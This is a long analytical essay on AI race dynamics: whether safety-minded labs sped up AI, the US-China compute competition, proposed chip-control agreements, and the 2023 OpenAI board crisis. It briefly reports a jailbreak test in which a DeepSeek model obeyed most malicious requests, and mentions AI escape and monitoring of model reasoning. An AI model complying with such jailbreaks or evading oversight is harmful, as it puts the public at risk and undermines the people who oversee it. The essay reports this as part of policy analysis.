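The usual defense of founding these companies is that somebody else would have done the same thing. Ngo replies that the somebody else was mostly another group of safety researchers. In 2022 the three companies with chatbots trained with human feedback were OpenAI (ChatGPT), DeepMind (Sparrow) and Anthropic (Claude), and people who worried about AI risk were deeply involved in all of them. Each group could truthfully say that the others would go ahead without it, but that doesn't excuse the three groups together.

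This also helps explain why estimates of the speed-up differ so much. Christiano guessed that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. One of Ngo's critics, who thinks his whole argument is overstated, estimates that the AI safety community sped up AI by 24 to 48 months at most. The critic's upper figure is about fifty times Christiano's because Christiano imagined removing one product while its competitors remained, whereas the critic imagined removing the whole community's contribution. The critic's comparison is closer to the one needed to judge whether these companies should have been founded.

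The critic meant the figure as a defense, since other people accuse the community of depriving the world of five years or even decades. But if the true figure was even half of the lower bound, researchers lost a year. The critic thinks the figure was no higher because other organizations were already scaling up their models and computing power by 2012.

*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay on the state of the industry, supports this to some extent. Before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and there were vast amounts of digital text to train on. The essay compares this to the 1990s, when computers and telephone lines were already in place and the world was ready for the Web. If the world was just as ready for AI, someone was going to start rapid development sooner or later. That makes decades of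 delay implausible, but a fairly small action could still have large consequences, and the question of who acted first is about a difference of a few years.

In August 2022, Jacob Hilton, who then worked at OpenAI, partly defended the company in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. He denied that its leaders dismissed existential risk or were unaware of the dangers of a race, and cited the Charter's promise to help a careful competitor that was close to building AGI. He thought the leaders disagreed with their critics mostly about facts. They considered a slow takeoff more likely, were more hopeful about solving alignment by experiment, and worried more about bad actors building AGI. He expected them to change their minds if the evidence went against their views.

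Readers were not reassured. One imagined a school that plans to have its pupils jump off a skyscraper and tells a worried parent that they will all wear hard hats. Another replied that the evidence might not come in time, because the worst problems would stay hidden while AI was weak. A third agreed that stopping at the last minute was better than nothing, but couldn't see why a company that understood races would behave as OpenAI did before that point. Hilton's defense is mainly about what OpenAI's leaders believed, but people who understand race dynamics can still make a race worse.

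Christiano, who had left OpenAI by then, was more direct in the same discussion. He thought OpenAI had meaningfully sped up the arrival of dangerous AI, and that this was "a significant cost that the organization did not adequately consider." Many of its safety-minded employees had objected to particular decisions. He also reported a common view at OpenAI that hardware, and research done elsewhere, largely determined when dangerous AI would arrive.

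He also gave some credit to the old argument about a compute overhang. In hindsight he thought the effect was real and outweighed all the direct safety work people could have done with a few extra years around 2017. When pressed, he said other losses were larger still, such as the time the AI safety community would have had to grow. In Ngo's comment thread, a reader who used to find the overhang argument "extremely convincing" wrote that recent events were reasonable evidence against it. The reader now thought that if the boom had come four years later, cheaper chips would not have made it go much faster.

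Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on how to supervise advanced AI, wrote the most useful reply to Ngo. He accepted that many of the cases were real, and that alignment work had attracted investment by making AI more valuable. He thought this was basically unavoidable, because many of the faults that annoy customers are alignment faults. But he objected that Ngo had treated the benefits as almost nothing. He argued that today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, and that they write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language that people can monitor. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of that to luck.

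The benefits Marks describes could justify the speed-up, but they don't rule it out, and he barely disputed that it happened. Ngo complains that people who set out to put safety ahead of capabilities ended up doing the reverse, and then found reasons why this was fine. That is a serious charge against their judgment, though people with good judgment can also make a bet that turns out badly. Ngo does not claim to know that the speed-up was bad for the world, because he doesn't trust anyone to work out such large consequences.

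### Claude in 2022

The best evidence of restraint is Anthropic's decision not to release a version of Claude it had in the spring of 2022. Even Ngo gives Anthropic credit for this. One reader of Ngo's history said it may have been "one of the most consequential decisions in the history of AI safety," because Claude might otherwise have become the chatbot that ordinary people use.

Anthropic gave up a great deal by not releasing its chatbot first, and the decision is hard to explain as a marketing trick. But it delayed the boom by at most about eight months, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. One reader wishes Anthropic had gone first and won the users who never try a second chatbot. Another thought this would have given Anthropic more political influence and OpenAI less, but left open whether Anthropic would have used that influence better. If Anthropic would have used it better,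 its sacrifice delayed the boom by a few months but gave a less careful competitor a large advantage.

The episode also counts against the idea that ChatGPT by itself brought AI forward by years, since another company already had a comparable system running. It doesn't rule out the larger charge that Anthropic's founders sped up the race. They had Claude in 2022 because they had spent the previous years learning how to build such models, partly at OpenAI, and they had published some of what they learned.

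### How long the leads lasted

In 2023 Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that none of this research had "established a commanding lead" for anybody. His examples were from a period when rivals could match a new model within months, and the situation was less simple over the next three years.

*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* says that OpenAI had three years of "mostly-unchallenged leadership" after ChatGPT. In late 2025 and early 2026, most insiders came to believe that Anthropic had pulled ahead where it mattered, especially in AI agents that write software. By May 2026 OpenAI had caught up, and its GPT-5.5 was widely considered about equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The essay does not predict which company will be ahead next.

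Meanwhile, three other companies had spent billions of dollars without keeping up. Meta had never produced a leading general-purpose model. Elon Musk's xAI could not use one of its two giant data centers and was handing it over to Anthropic. Google had done much better than either, but fewer than one percent of respondents to an informal survey preferred its model for coding, and several of its engineers reportedly threatened to leave if they had to give up Claude. The respondents may already have favored Anthropic, and the essay warns against dismissing Google because of its money, chips and data.

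Alexander was therefore right about the top of the field and too pessimistic about the rest of it. OpenAI was in front for three years, but much of its lead was in customers and fame, which don't give a company time to pause. The race argument depends on how long the leader could stop before another company overtook it. Between OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2026, that was probably a few months at most.

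The two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, were both founded by people who said they wanted to make AI safe, and each is the main reason the other can't risk stopping. If Anthropic had never existed, OpenAI would have faced only Google, Meta and xAI, and might have had the lead that the race argument requires. This is better evidence for the claim about competition than anything in the history of GPT. It isn't conclusive, because some of Anthropic's staff might have gone to Google and made it a stronger rival, and OpenAI might have wasted its lead or used it to make money.

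There is little sign that any company has given up any of its lead for safety since Anthropic held back Claude in 2022. The nearest case is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic at first shared only for cybersecurity work because it was so good at finding security flaws. This gave defenders some time to repair their software. But as *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* points out, Anthropic's own engineers could use Mythos while engineers elsewhere had only weaker models, in a year when AI was beginning to speed up AI research. Holding back a model this way protects the public from misuse, but it doesn't slow the company down and may even lengthen its lead.

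## Whether slowing down would hand the lead to China

If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all agreed to stop, Chinese companies could carry on without them. In his August 2022 Astral Codex Ten post on slowing AI, Alexander called China the biggest problem. Its government had declared leadership in AI a cornerstone of national security, and he thought it wanted AI for its surveillance state and for the pride of beating America at an advanced technology. He therefore added a third possibility, China in 2048, to the choice between OpenAI in 2040 and Facebook in 2044.

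He wrote that an agreement with China "sounds really hard," though perhaps not as hard as alignment. He still assumed it mattered a great deal which country got there first, but the next year he questioned that too.

### What the winners of earlier races won

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023), Alexander first supposed that AI is a normal transformative technology and asked what the winners of earlier "races" had gained. Thomas Edison may have won the electricity race. He got rich, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford founded companies that still matter, but Toyota and Tesla matter just as much. Nobody can say who won the computer race, and chip manufacturing is now centered in Taiwan. Alexander thought none of these technologies had changed the balance of power, except perhaps while British machines were breaking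 the German Enigma code.

Alexander argued that nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or doesn't. There is no slightly worse bomb that destroys half a city. America's enemies soon built their own, but its brief monopoly was enough to end a world war. When America invented stealth bombers, by contrast, its rivals had slightly worse, less stealthy planes. He thought AI was usually more like the bomber, since a country two years behind has a weaker model and can steal the technology to catch up.

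One reader of Astral Codex Ten replied that these had all been races. America dominated car manufacturing from about 1900 until the 1960s or 1970s, a period that included both world wars. By the second, the Germans had more horses than trucks, and the reverse was true of the Americans. Other readers answered that Germany was short of oil and had a smaller industrial base, so better car technology would not have helped it much.

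The history of the car partly supports both sides. Benz was German, so Germany had the car first, but it gained little from that, as Alexander would expect. America's ability to build trucks in huge numbers did matter, and that advantage lasted for decades. If AI resembles cars, a country should worry less about who trains the best model first than about who uses AI on the largest scale.

### What changes if AI improves itself

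Alexander thought people had picked up the phrase "AI race" from transhumanists, who expect technology to transform the human condition, without noticing what it assumes. Transhumanists have a special reason to care about being first, because if AI can redesign itself to be more intelligent, and each improvement speeds up the next, it might make thousands of years of progress in a few years. America could be six months behind China one day and find the next day that China has fusion power and starships. AI would then have a threshold, as nuclear weapons do, and the first country to cross it might win permanently.

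If an AI rewrites itself many times in one night, its makers have no chance to debug one version before the next appears. Everyone Alexander knew who believed in such a fast takeoff also expected it to end in disaster. He accused his opponents of contradicting themselves by dismissing alignment because AI was just another technology, then refusing to spend time on it because losing the race would be unacceptable. In his view, a delay does little harm if AI is an ordinary technology, but if progress is explosive, the winner needs alignment more than anyone.

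The argument works well at the two extremes but doesn't address the cases in between. Suppose AI takes a year to improve itself from human level to far beyond it. That may be slow enough for a careful developer to keep control, but fast enough for a six-month lead to be decisive. Alexander was skeptical of rapid self-improvement in 2023 because he expected a shortage of compute to hold it back often. By late 2025 he was telling readers of Strange Loop Canon, another blog, that he thought something like the AI 2027 scenario was the most likely future, though he would place it around 2032. By his own logic, he now has more reason to worry about both alignment and who is first.

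He also changed his tone about what losing would mean. In 2023 he had trouble caring who controlled an aligned superintelligence. He argued that Xi Jinping had put Uighurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and nobody could revolt against the owner of a superintelligence. He thought Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg would all be decent enough to share unlimited wealth. This argument is the weakest part of the essay, since fear of revolt is only one of the reasons people mistreat those in their power. Two years later he wrote that people who grasp what superintelligence could do don't want dictators to have it.

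### A lead as a limit on pausing

In *Pause For Thought* (October 2023), Alexander summarized a debate among people who feared AI but disagreed about pausing it. In this version of the race argument, the rival was China, and its lag limited how long the final pause could last. If China is two years behind, he wrote, the ideal pause seems to last 1.9999 years.

But if researchers still can't align the AI a few hours before the two years run out, the West gains nothing by building it before China does. The time limit makes sense only if the pause is likely to be long enough to solve alignment, or if an unaligned Chinese AI would be worse than an unaligned American one.

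Alexander said he would consider a strong pause if other countries joined, and otherwise a weaker one that would not put America behind. He thought "China will never agree" was a poor reason not to start negotiating, since America could refuse to sign if too few other countries agreed.

### The compute gap and the cost of safety rules

Alexander returned to the subject in November 2025, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. This time he accepted for the sake of argument that there was a race and asked how much safety rules would slow America down.

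He divided the competition into compute, the models that companies train with it, and the applications that people build with the models. He estimated that America had ten times as much compute as China, which he considered equivalent to a lead of one to two years. Models depend mainly on compute, so America was ahead there too. China's best chance was in applications. China planned to stay one to two years behind, partly by smuggling chips and copying American advances, while putting its weaker AI into factories, drones and robots faster than America could.

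The safety bills then under discussion would require large developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results. Alexander estimated that the testing would cost a company about $25 million, or about 0.1 percent of the $25 billion or more that training a model like GPT-6 might cost. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the true cost to about 1 percent. He allowed another 1 percent for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and a way to verify where chips are.

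An American company with a fixed budget could then train a model 9.8 times the size of China's best instead of 10 times (10 divided by 1.02). Alexander did not convert this loss into time, but his figures make it possible. If each tenfold difference in compute equals a lead of one to two years, the lost lead is one to two years multiplied by the base-10 logarithm of 1.02 (0.0086), or three to six days. The table applies the same method to larger costs and to Alexander's figures on chips.

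| Change | American compute advantage | Lead lost if a tenfold advantage is worth one year | Lead lost if it is worth two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to training costs | 10 to 9.8 | 3 days | 6 days |
| Safety rules add 10% | 10 to 9.1 | 15 days | 30 days |
| Ten separate rules add 10% each | 10 to 3.9 | 5 months | 10 months |
| Chip smuggling continues | 31 to 10 | 6 months | 12 months |
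| America sells advanced chips to China | 10 to 2 | 8 months | 17 months |

Alexander's chip figures come from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They compare the compute each country would add in 2026, so the losses would build up gradually. Even so, selling chips would shrink America's lead roughly a hundred times as much as the safety rules would. Alexander was annoyed that some people who attacked safety rules for helping China, such as the White House adviser David Sacks, also wanted to loosen chip controls. He considered ten separate 10 percent costs himself, and agreed that costs on that scale could decide a close race.

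Scott Alexander suspected the rules might even help America. Measures to keep an AI from escaping a data center also keep spies from stealing it, and tracking AI chips would make them harder to smuggle. A show of seriousness in Washington might strengthen Chinese officials who favor caution. Modest rules might also prevent a small disaster that would lead to much harsher rules, as the September 11 attacks did in aviation.

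This argument defends the bills convincingly, but it doesn't justify slowing down. Rules that shorten America's lead by three to six days also give alignment researchers only three to six extra days, plus whatever the tests find. A slowdown long enough to matter for alignment would use up much more of the lead. Alexander expected China to compete seriously on compute by about 2035 and then probably to pull far ahead, because it builds factories and power plants more easily. He wrote that if America had no superintelligence by then, "we are in trouble," and that he had no great plan for that situation. On that view, a long pause by America alone would hand the lead to China.

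### Krishnan's reply

Rohit Krishnan, who writes Strange Loop Canon, agreed with most of Alexander's points but not his conclusion. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he compared safety rules to Facebook's legal department. The department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, but he thought it slowed the company by far more than 2.5 percent. He argued that every additional approval makes an organization slower to try things, and that ambitious young researchers may not want to work where there is a lot of compliance. He also expected rules to accumulate, as they had in finance after 2008.

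Alexander answered in the comments that he had already multiplied the direct cost by ten to allow for complexity and delay, so Krishnan was counting them twice. Krishnan accepted 1 to 2 percent as an insider's estimate of the extra cost, but objected that Alexander treated friction as a tax rather than as a limit on how fast a company can move.

Krishnan is therefore questioning the premise that a rule's full burden can be expressed as a share of the training budget. He is right to, because a company can't always make up for lost time by buying more chips. But how much of its lead America loses depends on the kind of delay. If a law makes every American company wait a month before releasing a model, the country loses a month once, since the companies can train the next model while they wait. If a law slows every step of research by 10 percent, the country loses more than a month every year.

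The bills Alexander described would cause something closer to the one-time wait. One of Krishnan's readers pointed out that the leading companies already did almost everything the bills required voluntarily. Krishnan offered no evidence that publishing a policy or protecting whistleblowers slows down experiments. His objection would be much stronger against a law that required official approval at each stage of training.

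Even a single delay costs a company money, though. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted the policy writer Dean Ball as saying that a company earns back much of a new model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. Each week of delay shortens that period. A company that earns less can buy less compute, and Alexander doesn't account for this in his calculation.

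Krishnan also doubted that China was content to follow. Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese company DeepSeek, believes in superintelligence, and the government can redirect money quickly once it decides something matters. Alexander replied that China wasn't behaving like a country that expected superintelligence within five years. It was even rumored to be making its companies use inferior Chinese chips. Krishnan thought China might just be willing to accept losses now for independence later. Chinese officials could also change their minds, so America should not rely on their present skepticism for long.

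To show how much depended on such assumptions, Krishnan took five uncertainties, including the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. He divided each into four levels and asked Claude to simulate the 1,024 possible futures that resulted. He didn't claim the results were accurate. Alexander asked whether the simulation gave equal weight to a future where rules slow America by 1 percent and one where the lack of rules kills everyone. He agreed that rules were probably neutral or slightly harmful in most futures, but thought they prevented a catastrophe in a few. Krishnan replied that this was true only if these particular rules reduced the risk of catastrophe, which he doubted. They would still disagree about this even if they agreed on how much the rules would slow America.

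### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028*, published on May 14, 2026, describes two ways the competition could go. In the better one, America tightens its controls on chips and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028. In the worse one, China is only a few months behind, makes up the difference by adopting AI faster, and uses it for repression and cyberattacks.

Anthropic agrees with Alexander about what matters most. It cited an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which projected that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It said China remains close because of smuggling, Chinese companies' rental of American chips in foreign data centers, and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to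 China. Renting is harder to stop because the law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. According to a summary by the blog gu-log (2026), Anthropic noted that the House had voted 369 to 22 to close this gap but the Senate had not passed the bill.

Alexander wrote that America's lead was so large that safety rules would not threaten it. Anthropic, by contrast, wants a bigger lead first. It warned that if the lead stays small, companies will feel pressure to skip precautions and governments will hesitate to regulate. It added that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results, and that one DeepSeek model obeyed 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for evading safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

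A bigger lead would make it easier to be cautious, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will be. In the better future Anthropic describes, America is up to two years ahead in 2028 and the lead is still growing, so nobody has used it to pause. The time is supposed to give democracies "breathing room" to set rules. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in policies that weaken its Chinese competitors and promote American AI abroad. That doesn't make its figures wrong, but readers should look for evidence from people with no commercial stake.

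Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized the paper in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Anthropic had written that a government could field a new military capability within weeks. Ding replied that electricity took decades to transform armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. This supports Alexander's 2023 comparison but weakens the case for urgency, because chip controls may push China to build its own industry before the advantage becomes useful. Ding doubted that a large American lead would make AI safer, and warned that tighter controls would make cooperation harder. One of his readers objected that he had barely considered that AI might improve itself, in which case the history of electricity would be a poor guide.

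### The American lead in 2026

Most measurements put the American lead in models below Alexander's figure of one to two years. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14. Every frontier model in that period was American. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been 4 months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Anyone can download open-weight models, and many of them are Chinese.

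Other sources disagree about whether China is catching up. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, a US government center judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind and the gap to be widening, while independent measurements showed the gap to be roughly constant. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found the gap had largely closed. In August, NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max* described the American lead as no longer comfortable. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the gap's size depends on how it is measured, and that fitting a smooth trend might understate a sudden jump like Kimi K3's.

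Alexander's main calculation still holds if America's lead is seven months. If a tenfold compute advantage gives only that much of a lead, safety rules that add 2 percent to costs would shorten it by about two days. But the smaller lead strengthens Krishnan's objection, because a month of delay takes away 14 percent of a seven-month lead, compared with 4 to 8 percent of a lead of one to two years. The longest pause America could take alone and still finish first also falls, from almost two years in Alexander's example to about seven months. The leading American companies would all have to pause together, since they are closer to one another than to China.

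Alexander's prediction about chips has held up less well on politics than on technology. He wrote in 2025 that "cooler heads" had so far prevented direct sales of advanced chips to China. By the Beijing summit in May 2026, according to the podcast AI, Honestly, America had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, though the sales had stalled and the summit did not resolve this. How much the approvals reduce America's lead depends on how many chips arrive. If many do, America will have given up far more of its lead than it could have lost through the safety bills.

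China's chip industry is improving, but not fast enough to contradict Alexander's guess of about 2035. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) reports that Chinese firms' share of their home market for chipmaking equipment rose from 10 percent in 2021 to 21 percent in 2025. Better software may help too. Clark described in his newsletter a new system for testing how well AI models write code for Huawei's chips, and he considered the system an ingredient of self-improving AI in China. Anthropic's Opus 5 did best in the test.

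The evidence on applications is mixed. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) connects China's open models with its industrial dominance, much as Alexander did. In a discussion of *China won't win the AI race*, one participant argued that industrial automation might bring most of the strategic gains from AI, and that China had a better chance there. Ding disagrees that China is good at spreading technology, noting that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate despite the country's large cloud companies.

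### An agreement with China

By 2026 Alexander was focusing less on whether America could risk slowing down alone. In March he published *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a comic dialogue in which one speaker proposes a mutual pause with inspections and the other keeps attacking a unilateral one. He observed that almost nobody wants America to pause alone. When readers complained that he had made the other side look foolish, he replied in *Open Thread 427* that good objections existed, but that the public debate rarely got to them.

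In July he endorsed a detailed proposal from Daniel Kokotajlo's group, to which he had contributed some of the writing. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which America and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. Alexander explained in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how two governments that expect each other to cheat could still make a deal:

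1. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centers. The group estimates that this would find 98.5 percent of them.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centers that both countries can inspect.
4. They raise the permitted level of AI together, at the same rate.

The group calculates that a country secretly using the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. If these estimates are right, the agreement removes the race argument for about ten years, but not forever, because better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AI on much smaller machines.

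Alexander thinks China might agree because it shares some of America's fears and is losing, so an enforced tie would improve its position. This is plausible, but it fits poorly with his 2025 claim that China's leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, since a government that doesn't expect superintelligence has little reason to fear losing the race to build it. He also pointed out that year that a simple ban on building AI would favor China, which could keep developing its chips until the ban ended. Joint control of chip production is meant to solve that problem, but China would have to let a rival supervise the industry it has worked hardest to make independent.

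In June, the historian Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of any agreement between the two countries to limit AI. They did agree at the May summit to notify each other of significant AI incidents, but analysts called that agreement "thin on its substance."

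## The November 2023 attempt to remove Sam Altman

In November 2023, the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI used their strongest power and fired Sam Altman, but he was back within five days. Plans for slowing AI down assume that somebody can make a company stop, and at OpenAI this was the directors' job. They had a duty to OpenAI's mission, and the company had warned investors that it might never make a profit.

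### From the firing to Altman's return

The board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The outsiders were Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders voted Altman out and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

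In its announcement, quoted in *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* (2023), OpenAI's board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it and that it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead the company. The board also wrote that OpenAI "was deliberately structured to advance our mission." It gave no example of anything Altman had concealed.

Brockman left with Altman. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, but Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had not known the firing was coming. Nadella (2023) said in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that Microsoft remained committed to the partnership. He also wanted changes in how OpenAI was governed and complained that "surprises are bad," as Jones (2023) reported.

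Over the weekend Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. According to *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread* (Salter, 2023), by Monday morning 500 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign unless Altman returned. Nearly everyone at the company eventually signed it, including Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman three days before signing.

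The board gave in, and Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. Meyer (2023) noted in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* that Altman now faced an internal investigation.

### Toner's paper and the struggle over the board

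In October 2023 Toner and two colleagues had published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say. Promises are easy to make, so they looked for "costly signals," actions that would hurt anyone who was bluffing. As an example, they praised Anthropic for giving up an early release of Claude in 2022, and contrasted this with the launch of ChatGPT, which had pushed competitors to hurry.

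Altman considered the paper an attack on OpenAI's safety efforts. Toner defended it but apologized to the board for not foreseeing how people would read it. According to later reporting, Altman then approached other directors one at a time about replacing her. When they compared notes, some concluded that he had misrepresented their views by telling one director that another already wanted Toner gone.

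Many chief executives would object if a director publicly praised a competitor at the company's expense. But directors depend on the chief executive for most of what they know about the company, so if he lies to them about one another, they have good reason to doubt what else he tells them. Removing Toner would also have left the board with three members who worked for OpenAI and two who did not.

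A commenter on *OpenAI Facts from a Weekend*, a chronology posted on LessWrong, thought a chat among executives explained the timing of the firing. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, the commenter wrote that about two days beforehand, Sutskever saw executives discussing Toner in a chat channel and saying that the real problem was effective altruism, and that OpenAI needed to shed its associations with the movement. The chat may explain why Sutskever acted that week, but he later testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year.

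### Alexander's defense of effective altruism

Less than two weeks after the firing, Alexander published his first long response, *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (2023). He complained that everyone now agreed effective altruists had only ever done two things, endorse Sam Bankman-Fried and "bungle the recent OpenAI corporate coup." He answered with a long list of other things they had done, including saving about 200,000 lives, mostly from malaria.

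He estimated that charities the movement supports save about 50,000 people a year. If Americans ended gun violence, cured AIDS and melanoma, and prevented an attack on the scale of September 11, they would save about 44,000. He thought people overlooked this because they cared less about lives in poor countries than about boardroom drama.

He spent little of the essay on the firing itself. He listed effective altruists' two seats on OpenAI's board among the movement's achievements and boasted that it had "held majority control of OpenAI for one wild weekend." Later he counted the affair among the movement's "comparatively minor" mistakes, saying the board had fired a chief executive and "backpedaled after he threatened to destroy the company."

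Both descriptions need correcting. After the vote the board had four members, so Toner and McCauley made up half of it. Alexander gets a majority only by counting D'Angelo or Sutskever as an effective altruist, and a week later he wasn't sure whether D'Angelo was even committed to AI safety. The open threat to leave came from the employees, and Microsoft's job offers made it believable, though Altman may have encouraged them. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the board had heard Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup."

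Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later worked with Alexander on AI 2027, objected that the essay did not judge the movement by its own priorities. Many of its leaders consider AI the most important problem. Even without counting future generations, saving 200,000 of the world's eight billion people does as much good as lowering the risk of extinction by 0.0025 percentage points. If the firing changed the risk by more than that, it mattered more than all the lives on Alexander's list. Lifland thought it arguably had, but he couldn't tell whether it had raised or lowered the risk.

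Alexander answered part of this criticism by admitting a mistake. Ben West replied that Alexander was arguing on his opponents' terms, since people who don't worry about extinction would have stopped reading an essay full of such calculations. That is a reasonable way to defend malaria charities, but Alexander does worry about extinction, so he had no good reason to call the firing minor when its effect on that risk was still unknown.

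### Betting on why the board acted

Alexander returned to the subject in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023). Much of the column is about Manifold, a website where users bet play money on each other's questions, including one about why the board had fired Altman.

The most popular version of the question worked badly at first because anyone could add an answer. Users entered duplicates and answers that hardly differed, such as that Altman was dishonest and that he was manipulative. Suppose traders are 80 percent sure that dishonesty was the reason, but four of the answers are wordings of it. If the percentages have to add up to 100, each wording may show only 20 percent, which makes the traders seem to disagree about the reason when they mostly agree.

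The market's creator had promised to pay out on every answer that turned out to be true. Alexander pointed out that this encourages people to be as vague as possible, since a vague answer is more likely to be true. One user entered the board's explanation, that Altman had not been consistently candid, but it was disqualified because it explained nothing.

Alexander thought the creator would probably do better to choose a few mutually exclusive answers, plus "other." But under this design, new facts can put every plausible answer under "other." He preferred a second market that avoided overlapping answers and, as he understood it, could also split the payout between answers. If its creator decided the firing was 90 percent about an attempt to remove a director and 10 percent about AGI, the two answers would pay out in that proportion.

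By December, most traders favored the explanation that the board thought Altman was manipulating it to get rid of Toner. Reuters had connected the firing with Q*, an OpenAI model that had learned to do some mathematics. Traders believed that Q* existed but doubted that it was a breakthrough or had anything to do with the firing.

The traders were partly right. Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026) reports that Toner testified in 2026 that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior, so no one single cause." A market that makes people choose one cause cannot properly reward that answer, and a market that divides the credit still needs someone to decide each cause's share. Only a few people knew the directors' reasons in 2023, and most of them were not sharing what they knew.

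### Betting on whether the firing made AI safer

Alexander also discussed a market on whether people would think, a year later, that the firing had reduced the risk from AI. Its creator said the answer would depend on all the events the firing set off, including Altman's return.

In the pessimistic case, which he considered very strong, everything was back where it had started, except that AI companies had been "radicalized against EAs and safetyists." In the weaker, optimistic case, the board had stopped Altman from taking it over and turning OpenAI into an ordinary company racing for profit. The new board would have at least some members who cared about safety or the public good. He guessed that the directors had been trying to do this. He thought they had succeeded, but that a public relations disaster had overshadowed their "ambiguous business victory."

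Others were more optimistic. In *Dialogue on the Claim*, a LessWrong discussion during the crisis, one participant called the outcome "pretty clearly positive" because the leaders most focused on racing to AGI were moving from OpenAI to Microsoft. That argument failed within the week, because those leaders stayed at OpenAI. A trader in Manifold's *In a year, will we think that Sam Altman leaving OpenAI reduced* argued that the board could probably never have done much more than it did, even closer to AGI. The trader thought it was better for everyone to learn early that OpenAI needed stronger checks.

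Alexander's optimism depended on who joined the board next. He suggested that D'Angelo, Taylor and Summers might each choose two directors, giving safety advocates and businesspeople equal numbers, with Summers's choices breaking ties. He also considered that Taylor and Summers might just be "generic" people who were good at sitting on boards. Most of the candidates forecasters were betting on were Silicon Valley businesspeople, which supported the second possibility.

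The column also mentions a rumor that the board had explored a merger. Alexander wrote that he might have tried one himself if all his employees were about to leave, since safety advocates generally want fewer leading companies. Traders doubted that the board had tried. But Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed in court that the remaining directors had met with Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He was "not excited" about the idea.

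### What Alexander learned later

The firing was still a mystery in December, when Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2023) released a story by Alexander satirizing it. In the story, strangers cannot stop discussing the firing, and an Uber driver asks, "What did Ilya see?"

Alexander's explanation kept changing. In a later post collected on *Altman*, he wrote that Altman had caused the coup by trying to fire independent directors. He added that Altman had since fired all of them, except possibly D'Angelo, and "handpicked their replacements." This overstates Altman's role, since Toner and McCauley left as part of the settlement, and Alexander had described the new directors in 2023 as acceptable to both sides. In his 2025 essay on OpenAI's restructuring, he wrote that a faction of idealists on the board "got cold feet."

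He changed his mind again in Astral Codex Ten's *Links For April 2025* (2025), after a new book told most of the story. He reported that the real reason for the firing was that Altman "wasn't consistently candid," so the explanation the market had rejected was about right. He still wondered why the board had explained itself so badly, and suspected that it had relied too heavily on Murati while she was "playing both sides off against each other."

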